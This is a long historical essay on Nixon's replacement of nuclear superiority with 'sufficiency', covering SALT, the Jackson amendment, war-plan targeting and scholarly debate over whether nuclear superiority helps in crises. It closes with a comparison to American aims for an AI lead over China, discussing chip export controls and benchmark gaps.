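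Administration witnesses told Congress that the United States was well protected by its lead in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and technology. Jackson did not think this lead would last. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, according to a newspaper report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). The Soviet Union could develop MIRVs during the five years of the agreement and put more warheads on its larger missiles. The Chiefs had made the same point in June.

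Jackson proposed amending the resolution that approved the agreement, rather than trying to defeat the agreement itself. His amendment asked the President to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. The word "intercontinental" helped him because it excluded American aircraft in Europe, which Moscow wanted to count.

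According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), Jackson wanted language that almost nobody could oppose, so that he could later judge whether the administration had obeyed it. The White House gave no sign of accepting his reasoning until the Foreign Relations Committee had approved the agreements without reservations. It changed its position after Jackson dropped a tougher proposal that threatened to cancel the agreement over further Soviet building. The Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35 on 14 September, according to Voteview, and the House accepted the amended resolution 308 to 4 on 25 September.

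For Nixon this was a minor concession in the short term. He faced an election in seven weeks, and the amendment did not change the agreement he had signed and only "urges and requests" action from the President. But it weakened the doctrine of sufficiency. Nixon's criteria were in a secret directive that he could revise, while Jackson's standard was now in a public law. That law discouraged any future president from signing a treaty that left the United States with fewer missiles, even if it still had enough to deter an attack.

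Nixon made further concessions after he was re-elected. Gerard Smith and many of the arms control agency's senior staff left, and General Edward Rowny, whom Jackson favoured, replaced the Chiefs' representative at the talks.

### The argument that inferiority invites coercion

The critics' best argument was about what Soviet leaders might do without fighting a war. In a 1972 hearing that Pry and Hostyn reproduce, Jackson asked William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the arms talks, whether the President should be left with no option except to attack Soviet cities from submarines if a Soviet first strike destroyed America's land-based missiles. Van Cleave called that "an intolerable situation" and doubted that a president would use the option.

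A rough calculation shows why the heavy missiles worried them. If the Soviet Union put three separately aimed warheads on each of its 313 heavy missiles, it would have 939 warheads. If each had an 80 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman missile, together they would destroy about 750 of the 1,000. The Soviet Union would still have more than 2,000 other missiles to deter the President from attacking its cities, so he might give way in a crisis before anyone fired.

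An ally that saw the Soviet Union pull ahead in missiles might assume that Washington would back down, and make its own arrangements with Moscow. The critics could fairly say that Nixon had already accepted much of this argument in his public definition of sufficiency.

The administration replied that the United States had more warheads and bombers than the Soviet Union, that the gap in missile numbers was temporary, and that it had no plans to build extra missiles during the agreement's five years anyway. Without an agreement, the Soviet force would probably have grown further.

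A study for Moorer also suggested that the feared attack was very difficult. Lieutenant General Arthur Oberbeck reported in February 1971 that the Soviet Union would have to catch the bombers on the ground, prevent the Minutemen from launching, disable the ABM radars and disrupt the submarines, all at nearly the same time. If each task had an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of completing all four would be

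0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A failed attack would result in the destruction of the Soviet Union. Oberbeck thought such an attack might never happen, and that sensible protection of American forces could make the risk negligible.

This answered the fear of a surprise attack well, but the fear of coercion less completely. Soviet leaders could benefit without carrying out the attack if an American president thought they might, and no one could calculate how he would behave.

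The later record is mixed. Critics pointed to Soviet interventions in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan after the United States lost its lead, much as State Department analysts had predicted in 1967. But Moscow had sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when the United States had more missiles and bombers. In October 1973, Moscow threatened to send forces to the Middle East, but did not send them after the United States put its forces on alert. None of these cases shows that missile totals decided the outcome.

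### From Safeguard's supporters to the 1980 platform

Some later critics of sufficiency began as Nixon's allies. In May 1969, former Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze, former Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Albert Wohlstetter formed the Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy to help get Safeguard through the Senate. Their young researchers included Paul Wolfowitz and Richard Perle, who soon went to work for Jackson. The committee gave senators technical arguments against the scientists who opposed Safeguard, and the Senate voted in favor of the system.

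Other critics came from the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which Nixon and Laird had appointed in 1969 to study how the Pentagon was run. After the panel reported on management and organisation in July 1970, seven of its members, including Lewis Powell, whom Nixon later appointed to the Supreme Court, added a statement called "The Shifting Balance of Military Power". They warned that the strategic balance was moving in Moscow's favour and that the United States could become a second-rate power. They wanted the public to understand the danger and the government to reverse the trend. Their statement did not change Nixon's policy, but it gave conservatives an alarming assessment from people he had chosen.

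The concessions Nixon and his successors made to the military and to Jackson lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Concession | Main supporters | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | The Joint Chiefs, Jackson | One site opened in 1975 and closed within months |
| Trident submarine | The Navy | The first entered service in 1981 |
| B-1 bomber | The Air Force | President Carter cancelled production in 1977; President Reagan revived it in 1981 |
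| Submarine cruise missile | The Joint Chiefs, Laird | The Navy deployed it in the 1980s |
| Equal ceilings | Jackson, the Joint Chiefs | President Ford agreed to them in principle in 1974; the Senate never approved the resulting treaty |

The weapons programmes kept the Joint Chiefs' support longest. In 1979 the Chiefs still cautiously supported SALT II, the treaty with equal ceilings that Carter signed that June, even though he had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977. Equal ceilings did much less to satisfy Jackson, although his own amendment had produced them. About two years after the amendment, in November 1974, Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each. Jackson objected that this was too high, and he went on to criticise the advantage that larger missiles gave the Soviet Union. He later opposed SALT II and compared the policy behind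 it to appeasement.

Nitze, who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, resigned from the delegation in 1974 and argued in 1976 that heavier Soviet missiles could eventually give Moscow a usable advantage. That year Ronald Reagan, running against Ford for the Republican nomination, told voters that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in military power. Ford stopped using the word "détente" for his policy towards Moscow and narrowly won the nomination.

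In November 1976, days after Carter won the presidency, Nitze and other critics announced the Committee on the Present Danger. They said that the Soviet Union was seeking dominance through an unparalleled military build-up, and called for higher American defence spending. One of the committee's co-chairmen was David Packard, who had advised Nixon against seeking dominance in 1969. He may not have changed his mind, since someone could think that neither country could achieve dominance and still worry about what would happen if Moscow tried.

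The committee campaigned against SALT II, and in January 1980, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to suspend debate on the treaty. Reagan had joined the committee by then. In July the Republican Party nominated him on a platform that promised to close the gap with the Soviet Union and eventually achieve "military superiority", the goal that Nixon had replaced with sufficiency eleven years earlier. Like the 1968 platform, it listed weapons to build but gave no number of missiles that would count as superiority.

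## Checking whether conduct matched the doctrine

A government can change its public doctrine without changing the weapons it buys or the targets it plans to hit. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) therefore separates what American leaders declared about nuclear weapons from which weapons they bought, how they planned to use them and how they stationed them. If Washington really accepted parity, each of these should show some sign of it.

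In July 1972 a member of Kissinger's staff explained to him, in *HAK Talking Points* (1972), that the criteria in NSDM 16 dealt with acquiring weapons, not using them. The American war plan, the SIOP, followed a separate targeting policy. Three years after Nixon defined sufficiency, that policy had changed little since McNamara's staff wrote it in the early 1960s.

### What Nixon and Kissinger thought of the lost lead

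Nixon thought the loss of nuclear superiority hurt the United States. In February 1969 a briefer told the National Security Council that the United States could have won "under any circumstances" during the Cuban missile crisis, but no longer could. Schwartz (2012), in a review of the published documents, reports that Nixon found the change "astounding" and expected it to make Soviet foreign policy more aggressive. "Our bargaining position has shifted," Nixon told the council. "We must face facts." He dismissed as "baloney" the policy of flexible response, which meant answering an attack on Europe in stages before resorting to all-out nuclear war.

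Nixon accepted parity as a fact but disliked it. He later told Congress that small numerical advantages had little military relevance, but that doesn't contradict his dislike of parity, because the lead he regretted losing was large.

Nixon also kept using nuclear forces to pressure other governments. In October 1969, four months after NSDM 16, the Joint Chiefs carried out a nuclear alert that they called a readiness test. The State Department's historians acknowledge that they found no definitive explanation for it in the documents. Nixon may have wanted to frighten Moscow and Hanoi into a settlement in Vietnam, or to deter a Soviet attack on China after that year's border clashes. Schwartz finds the first explanation more convincing, partly because Haldeman's diary records Kissinger's hope that the exercise would "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. If that was the purpose, the alert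 failed. The CIA saw no sign of acute Soviet concern, and the war went on.

Kissinger described this way of bargaining in a meeting around the end of Nixon's first term. According to a Pentagon note published by the National Security Archive, he said the President's strategy in Vietnam and the Middle East was to push "so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we may be crazy". A president can try this without having more missiles than his opponent. Nixon had given up on a larger force, but he still hoped to gain from the fear of nuclear war.

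Kissinger's own views are harder to determine. At a news conference in Moscow on 3 July 1974, when he was Secretary of State, he asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He also asked what it meant "at these levels of numbers" and what anyone could do with it. In a 1982 book excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy, the American strategist Keith Payne treats the remark as a defence of the unequal missile ceilings of 1972. Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* connects it to the equal ceilings that Ford and Brezhnev agreed on in November 1974. In either case, Kissinger was speaking as a negotiator who needed Americans to worry less about the numbers.

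Five years later, out of office, he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he regretted the question, which "reflected fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He said the race became futile if both countries maintained the balance, but if the United States dropped out, a younger generation of Soviet leaders would probably work out what to do with superiority. In a speech in Brussels on 1 September 1979, he added that Western strategy had relied "perhaps exclusively" on superior American nuclear power, so even equality was "a revolution in NATO doctrine".

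Kissinger's view changed less than Payne suggests when he calls this a rediscovery of the political significance of superiority. Kissinger's 1979 statements agree with the worries about NATO that he raised with the council in February 1969, and his famous question of 1974 is the exception. He had political reasons for what he said in both 1974 and 1979, since by 1979 he was commenting on another president's treaty. The private record of 1969 is the best guide to what he believed, and it shows that he thought the lost lead had been worth something but could not see how to get it back.

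### More warheads on the same number of missiles

The Minuteman force reached its limit of 1,000 missiles in April 1967. Njolstad notes that the ceilings McNamara set at about that time lasted well into the 1980s. Anyone who counted only missiles would conclude that the United States had stopped taking part in the arms race.

MIRVs let the same launchers cover many more targets. A submarine carrying 16 Polaris missiles could attack 16 separate targets, and with Poseidon missiles it could attack 160. The number of American strategic warheads rose from about 4,000 in 1970 to about 8,500 in 1975, slightly ahead of the forecast State Department analysts made in 1967.

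The official reason for MIRV was to get through Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that reason, but deployment continued. Officials could have justified the extra warheads as insurance in case Moscow abandoned the treaty, but the government also began looking for other uses for them. Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* explains that Pentagon officials saw even before the treaty that they would have to find new targets for thousands of warheads. In 1972 a Pentagon panel proposed aiming more weapons at the industries and institutions the Soviet Union would need to recover from a war. Burr suspects that this was partly to find a use for the new warheads.

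This is the strongest evidence that Nixon did not fully accept parity. If the United States had needed 8,500 warheads only because of Soviet defences, fewer should have been enough once the treaty limited those defences. Nixon did not want to reduce the number, and NSDM 16 did not require him to.

The record on accuracy is more mixed. McNamara chose a version of the Minuteman III warhead system that was less able to destroy silos than it could have been, and he cancelled the Mark 17, a re-entry vehicle intended for hardened targets. He worried that Soviet leaders would fear a first strike. Nixon gave similar reassurance in 1971, telling Congress that American warheads were too small and inaccurate to threaten Soviet silos.

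In June 1972, James Schlesinger, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the United States could not carry out limited nuclear strikes unless its land-based missiles could destroy hardened targets. Two years later, as Secretary of Defense, he told the National Security Council that the country could manage even if it stopped nuclear tests altogether. "The important measures are accuracy and RV development," he said, according to the State Department minutes. An RV, or re-entry vehicle, carries the warhead down through the atmosphere.

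Some arithmetic shows why he cared more about accuracy than explosive power. The distance from which a warhead can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its yield, so halving the typical miss is worth as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. A one-megaton warhead could destroy a typical silo from 0.4 miles away. For a 150-kiloton warhead, the distance is

0.4 × ∛0.15 ≈ 0.21 miles

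That smaller warhead has about a 39 percent chance of destroying the silo if half of all shots land within a quarter of a mile, and more than an 85 percent chance if half land within an eighth of a mile. Engineers could therefore turn a weapon that posed little threat to silos into a serious threat by improving its accuracy. They would not have needed to add missiles or warheads or test a larger bomb, so counting weapons would not have revealed the change.

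### The war plan and the search for smaller options

On 27 January 1969, the day he first endorsed "sufficiency" in public, Nixon went to the Pentagon for a briefing on the war plan. Burr quotes a member of the National Security Council staff as saying that the briefing "appalled" Nixon. The plan gave the president five choices. Three were pre-emptive attacks, for use if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was imminent, and two were for retaliation.

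By 1971 the largest pre-emptive attack in the US nuclear war plan would have used about 4,200 weapons against 6,500 installations in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and the largest retaliatory attack would have used about 4,000 against 6,400. Burr reports in his collection of documents on the plan that the smallest attack of either kind required about 3,200 weapons. The president could not order a small attack, although he could withhold strikes on whole countries or on the command centres in Moscow and Beijing.

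Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces came first on the list of targets, as they had under McNamara, even while he defined deterrence in terms of destroying cities and factories. According to Njolstad, 7 percent of American ICBMs, or about 74 missiles, were aimed at cities and factories in 1968. The plan therefore looked much more like preparation for fighting a war than either assured destruction or sufficiency did.

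The targeting plan is weaker evidence of Nixon's intentions than it seems, because he had inherited it. According to his colleague McGeorge Bundy, McNamara had left the targeting largely alone because he found it easier to control what the military bought if he did not also challenge its targets.

Nixon and Kissinger did try to change the nuclear war plan. Kissinger wanted "smaller packages", strikes with few enough weapons that a president might believably threaten them over Europe or the Middle East. The Joint Chiefs objected that the parts of the plan depended on one another. A small attack on some Soviet missile bases could provoke Moscow into firing its other vulnerable weapons before it lost them, and those weapons might destroy American forces that the main plan needed. The Chiefs also thought that planning for small strikes would weaken deterrence by suggesting that the United States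 might hold back.

Other officials doubted that the fighting would stay limited. In May 1969 Kissinger asked how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people. R. Jack Smith of the CIA replied that once nuclear weapons started landing, "the response is likely to be irrational". A Pentagon study that year found that the United States could carry out an attack it had planned in advance, but that its command centres were too likely to be destroyed for it to direct a limited war.

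Kissinger kept pressing for limited nuclear options. He visited Strategic Air Command in March 1970, and its commander later reported that his officers had deliberately avoided discussing certain aspects of the plan. That July Kissinger complained to Nixon about the "horror strategy", but Nixon was not keen to order another study. A government committee finally recommended some limited options in January 1972. It also warned that having them could make nuclear weapons more tempting to use, and that it had no reliable evidence that the Soviets planned to answer a limited attack with a limited one.

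### NSDM 242 and what came of it

In early 1972 Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, to lead the panel to review the targeting policy. By mid-year the panel had proposed three sizes of attack. Major options were much the same as the existing plan. Selective options might hit, for example, the Soviet naval or ground forces threatening NATO. Limited options would use a few weapons to gain a local advantage or to signal that a larger war was close. If the fighting could not be contained, American forces would try to leave the Soviet Union with as little military power and capacity to recover as possible.

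This last aim was close to a condition the Joint Chiefs had failed to get into NSDM 16, that the United States should come out of a nuclear war relatively well. The doctrine's standard for buying weapons left that condition out, but the later plan for using them included a similar aim.

Some of Kissinger's advisers were uneasy. In December 1973 Winston Lord, who ran policy planning at the State Department, sent him a paper arguing that the government was coming close to treating the use of nuclear weapons as routine, and that if Soviet leaders accepted the American approach, they might do better in a tit-for-tat exchange than the United States. Kissinger wrote on it, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

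Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM 242) on 17 January 1974. In it he ordered the military to prepare a wide range of limited options, meant to end a war early and on acceptable terms. Burr considers it the first attempt by a president to impose specific guidelines on nuclear war planning. Schlesinger had described parts of the policy to reporters a week earlier, so the press called it the Schlesinger doctrine.

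His detailed instructions followed in April. Planners were to do moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese economic base for war, and they could ask for a 90 percent or better chance of destroying some targets. If one warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying a target, two independent warheads have a 91 percent chance. A planner who wanted 90 percent would therefore need twice as many warheads for the same list, which is one way surplus warheads can become required.

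The results disappointed Kissinger. "The SIOP is still the same," he said in mid-1975, and the new version of the war plan, completed in early 1976, still consisted mainly of very large attacks. American planners produced truly small options only later. The CIA had reported in August 1974 that Soviet leaders were less likely to adopt limited intercontinental strikes than limited strikes in Europe or against China. In a limited strike on the Soviet Union, the United States would have relied on those leaders to recognise a kind of restraint that they had shown little interest in practising.

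Limited options are evidence for both sides of the argument about parity. A president with a first-strike capability would have had less need of them, so the search for them is partly a sign that Nixon and Kissinger knew superiority was gone and wanted to go on protecting allies without it. But Schlesinger's version required missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. Soviet planners had no way of knowing that the United States would fire only a few, so a policy that began by accepting parity could lead to weapons that threatened it.

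### How historians read the record

Payne complained in 1982 that the United States really had accepted the growth of Soviet forces, watching it "with relative passivity" because officials had adopted a theory in which small advantages made almost no difference. He could cite the ceilings of 1972 and a January 1979 statement by Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, that "we avoid the capability of eliminating the other side's deterrent". But the United States also doubled its warheads in five years, which a passive country would not have done, so Payne's argument fits what officials said and signed better than what they built.

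Njolstad reaches almost the opposite conclusion, which he calls "a continuous search for superiority". He argues that throughout the Cold War the United States wanted to deter a war if it could and win one if it had to. When Laird announced strategic sufficiency in March 1971 as a change from assured destruction, he changed only the terminology. The unaltered war plan and the shift in the late 1960s from adding missiles to improving them both support this.

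Yet Njolstad also writes that supporters of parity dominated American policy for about a decade after the Cuban missile crisis, and that supporters of superiority began to regain influence in the mid-1970s. If so, more than the vocabulary must have changed during that period. He attributes Nixon's inaction on strategy to Vietnam, poor command systems, inaccurate warheads, and hopes of restraining the Soviet build-up through SALT. These are reasons to pause the search for superiority, and nobody can be sure whether Nixon would have resumed it if they had disappeared.

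Burr argues that sufficiency was meant to make the new administration's strategy look "innovative and moderate", while Kissinger's real interest was in weapons a president could threaten to use. The Pentagon note of about 1972 supports him, since it records a meeting in which Kissinger concentrated on plans for use and said almost nothing about declared policy or weapons purchases. When Burr published his documents in 2005, the Foster panel's report was still secret, so historians relied on summaries by Kissinger's staff and on interviews, which were the main source for Terry Terriff's 1995 book on the panel. However, officials did use the sufficiency criteria to judge SALT proposals, which weakens the view that sufficiency was only presentation. Kissinger's inattention to the criteria in 1972 does not prove that they had no effect in 1969.

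At a conference at Williams College in March 2012, historians discussing the newly published documents were still divided. According to Schwartz, some saw the Nixon years as a real move towards a more limited foreign policy. Others thought American leaders were as committed to the Cold War as ever and had only needed new ways to wage it.

The evidence fits the second view better, with an important qualification. Nixon accepted major limits when he stopped trying to get a force that could disarm the Soviet Union and signed a treaty that left American cities open to attack. Within those limits, he and his officials competed hard over warheads, accuracy and war plans. They had accepted that neither country could win a nuclear war, but they still thought advantages short of victory were worth having.

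### What superiority had been worth

Whether Nixon gave up anything valuable depends on whether a larger arsenal helps a country get its way. Two articles in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* gave conflicting answers.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 "crisis dyads", each pairing a state with one opponent in a particular crisis, where both had nuclear weapons. States with the larger arsenal were more likely to achieve their goals. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the difference was more than tenfold.

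His explanation begins with the idea of a crisis as a contest in running risks. In a simplified version, a leader will hold out as long as the chance of war, *p*, multiplied by the damage he expects from it, *D*, is less than the value he puts on winning, *V*:

p × D < V, or p < V/D

By Packard's 1969 figures, a war begun by the Soviet Union would kill 140 million Americans and about 90 million Soviet citizens. If both leaders thought the prize was worth nine million lives, the Soviet leader would accept a 10 percent risk of war and the American president only about 6 percent, so the president would give way first. The damage criterion in NSDM 16 rested on the same reasoning.

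In an H-Diplo roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argued that Kroenig had not overcome the long-standing case against the value of superiority when each side can destroy the other. A leader facing 90 million deaths may be no bolder than one facing 140 million, because either toll would end his country as he knows it. The formula treats the extra 50 million as decisive, and no one can test that on people who have never faced the choice.

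*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 "compellent" threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state threatened force to make another change what it was doing or give something up. Nuclear states were no more successful than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann reasoned that such threats work best when the state making them could simply take what it wants, or could punish a refusal without suffering much itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at both, since they wreck the territory in dispute and bring severe consequences for whoever uses them. The paper allowed that they may still be useful for deterring attacks.

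The two studies compared different groups of states and defined success differently. Most states since 1918 had no nuclear weapons, so Sechser and Fuhrmann could compare nuclear states with the rest, while Kroenig compared nuclear states only with one another. Kroenig counted a state as successful if it achieved its goals, so a state that wanted only to keep what it had could succeed without making anyone give anything up. Sechser had built a separate dataset because, as he wrote in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the standard ones did not distinguish threats meant to change a situation from threats meant to preserve it.

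If a larger American arsenal helped keep Soviet forces out of West Berlin, for example, superiority was valuable. But a study of compellence would miss that benefit, because no threat had forced a change.

But some disagreement remains. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-examined both studies in *Survivability Not Superiority*. They report that Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no advantage in having the larger arsenal, and, as their title suggests, they place more weight on whether a state's weapons would survive an attack.

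Some results may also depend on arbitrary coding choices, such as which state counts as the challenger. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley raised this concern in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* review of nuclear coercion. He gave the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Soviet Union challenged the United States by sending the missiles and the United States challenged the Soviet Union by demanding their removal. With only 52 pairs, some from the same crisis, a few such choices can matter a good deal. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a related explanation for the conflicting results. Different crises work in different ways, so a researcher's choice of cases and methods can make the effect of nuclear weapons look large, small or absent.

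*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) criticised both camps for neglecting strategic selection. States choose which disputes to turn into threats, and their opponents choose whether to give in beforehand. Suppose that a nuclear state has 100 disputes and its opponents quietly concede 60 of them. It makes threats in the other 40, against its most stubborn opponents, and succeeds in 12. A state without nuclear weapons also has 100 disputes but gets no quiet concessions, so it makes 100 threats and succeeds in 30. Both states' threats succeed 30 percent of the time, but the nuclear state gets its way in 72 disputes and the other in 30.

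The bias can also make superiority look more useful than it is, if states with larger arsenals start disputes mainly when they expect to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection, but researchers can only guess at disputes that left no trace because one side gave way early.

None of this research clearly shows what Nixon lost. Under the 1972 agreement the Soviet Union had more missiles and the United States had more warheads, so even someone convinced by Kroenig would have to decide which arsenal was larger. Kroenig's result would also be no reason to want superiority unless the United States could have kept it. Packard had concluded that Moscow would cancel out any new lead, and a temporary advantage in some future crisis was a poor return on several billion dollars a year.

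### Telling an accepted parity from a renamed race

The size of the defence budget alone is a poor sign of whether Nixon followed his doctrine. In *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs published in TIME in 1982, Kissinger wrote that Nixon consistently picked the highest budget the Defense Department offered him and had to fight congressional cuts of some $40 billion. Kissinger was answering conservatives who blamed détente for American weakness, and his claim is hard to reconcile with Nixon's choice of a cheaper conventional strategy in 1969. On a White House tape that Schwartz quotes, Nixon also talks of getting rid of air wings, Air Force generals and "some of the Navy crap too".

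The kinds of weapons a government buys are better evidence than the amount it spends. Quieter submarines and better-protected bombers help a country retaliate without threatening the other side's weapons, while more accurate warheads and nationwide missile defences can help it strike first. A government that had accepted parity would spend mainly on weapons for retaliation, and would sometimes turn down a weapon it could afford, as McNamara did with the Mark 17. It could still have honest reasons for buying some accurate weapons, so a single programme proves little, but several programmes that all make a disarming strike easier are a more serious warning.

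Targeting plans would be better evidence if outsiders could see them in time. Burr published his account of the 1971 options 34 years later, and much of the detail was still secret. Soviet leaders had to judge American intentions from alerts, exercises and missile tests, which can make a cautious government look aggressive. When the plans become available, the important question is whether planners still ask for the ability to destroy the other side's nuclear forces first, as Nixon's planners never stopped doing.

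Weapons research often shows a government's direction before its forces do. Brown's promise to leave the Soviet deterrent alone included the qualifier "insofar as we might be able to do so". The M-X, the kind of missile Schlesinger had asked for in 1972, entered service in the 1980s. Accuracy is especially hard to track from outside because it can improve without changing how a missile looks.

The best sign that a government accepts sufficiency is an offer, in treaty negotiations, to limit something in which it leads. The United States instead kept MIRVs and bombers out of the 1972 limits on offensive weapons, and Nixon was frank about how little those limits constrained it. "We agreed not to do things we were not going to do anyway," he told the council shortly before his 1974 trip to Moscow, according to the State Department minutes. "We can't tell the world this." He argued that Congress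 would restrain the United States with or without a treaty, so a treaty based on equality was worthwhile because it also restrained the Soviet Union.

The council was discussing a ban on underground nuclear tests above a certain size, probably 150 kilotons. Its members judged the proposal mainly by which country would gain. Schlesinger thought it favoured the Soviet Union, because it would leave Soviet scientists free to catch up on small warheads while stopping Americans from working on large ones. Kissinger thought it would freeze an American advantage. When Admiral Moorer warned that the Soviet Union might rush through its tests before the ban began, Nixon said the United States could speed up its own, and Schlesinger replied that it planned to.

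The ABM Treaty is the best evidence on the other side, but Nixon may have conceded less in it than it appears. He reminded the council in 1974 that he had won the Senate's support for missile defence by a single vote, and he could not have counted on Congress to pay for the rest.

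## The American aim in AI, the size of the lead and the politics of changing course

Nixon lowered the American aim in nuclear weapons from superiority to sufficiency, but since 2022 American leaders have raised their aim in AI from a limited lead to one with no upper limit.

The change began with export controls. For years the government had used what Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale". The United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, and as its own technology improved, it could sell them better products. On 16 September 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said this approach no longer suited the times and that for some technologies "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

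Sullivan's examples were advanced logic and memory chips, not AI systems, but companies need large numbers of these chips to train and run AI. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful ones and of equipment for making them. Sullivan also praised the controls on Russia, which he said had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He thought such controls could hurt adversaries as well as protect an American lead. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to hold China back, not only stay ahead of it.

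He did not think this ruled out diplomacy. In a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, he summed up Biden's approach as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition".

### Dominance, winning and staying ahead

President Trump set a more ambitious aim in July 2025, when he wrote in his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that it was a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan, quoted by Asia Times, opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares this race to the space race, which the United States won. The comparison is a poor one because AI, unlike the race to the Moon, has no agreed finish line.

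Trump kept to this aim when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days after they met at the White House, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

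By November his position was less clear. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but said the technology had "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". At the same press conference he said, "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told CNBC the same day that the United States was obviously ahead and "must stay ahead".

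American leaders have used these phrases as if they meant the same thing, but they would require different policies. The United States could stay ahead with a lead of one month. It could never achieve a lead "as large as possible", since any lead could be larger. Dominance would require a lead so big that China could not challenge it, and winning would require the race to end. None of these statements includes a test officials could use to judge whether the country had met the aim, and neither did the Republican promise of pre-eminence in 1968.

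### Selling China older chips

The government has acted less ambitiously than it talks. It allows Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 processors to China under licence. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he said he could accept selling it none, but warned that China would then make its own. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he had also told Fox News that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them.

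This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned. Some arithmetic shows how much of a handicap it would be. Suppose that chips of a given price become twice as fast every two years. A Chinese company limited to chips three years old would then need

2^(3/2) ≈ 2.8

times as many chips as an American company to do the same work. It would also need more electricity and more buildings. That is a serious disadvantage, but a rich company could overcome much of it by spending more. A ban on all sales would leave China dependent on its own chips and on smuggling, so the handicap could be much larger, but Chinese chip makers would also have a guaranteed market at home.

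On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened export controls with a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. HeadTopics reports that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would make much of that exemption pointless.

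The United States therefore has at least two chip policies. One is to sell China older chips while keeping a lead, and the other is to try to cut off China's access to the best chips wherever they are. A government that wanted dominance would choose the second, but it could accept the first if it wanted to stay a few years ahead in chips.

### How far behind China is

Trump says the United States is leading in AI "by a lot". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more cautious. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The size of the lead depends heavily on how it is measured.

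The simplest measures are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the best American and Chinese models on four of them. The table gives the American lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Questions with text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
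| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The small gap in these scores at the end of 2024 may understate the American lead. The best models were by then answering about 90 percent of the MMLU questions correctly, and some of the questions have faulty answers, so a better model had little room to score higher. The gap was larger on harder tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the U.S. Commerce Department, found that the best American model it tried solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company. The department also promotes American AI, but the result fits the general pattern that gaps look larger on long and difficult tasks.

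A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in test scores. Researchers estimate it by counting the months between an American model first reaching a certain level and a Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

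Months and capability can give opposite answers about whether China is catching up. If the best American models improve by *r* points a month on some index, and China is *L* months behind, the gap in points is roughly

g = r × L

If *r* is one point a month and the lag is seven months, the gap is seven points. If American progress doubles to two points a month and China stays seven months behind, the gap grows to 14 points. The American lead would double in capability while staying the same in time. A lag of a few months could therefore count as near-parity when progress is slow and as a large advantage when it is fast.

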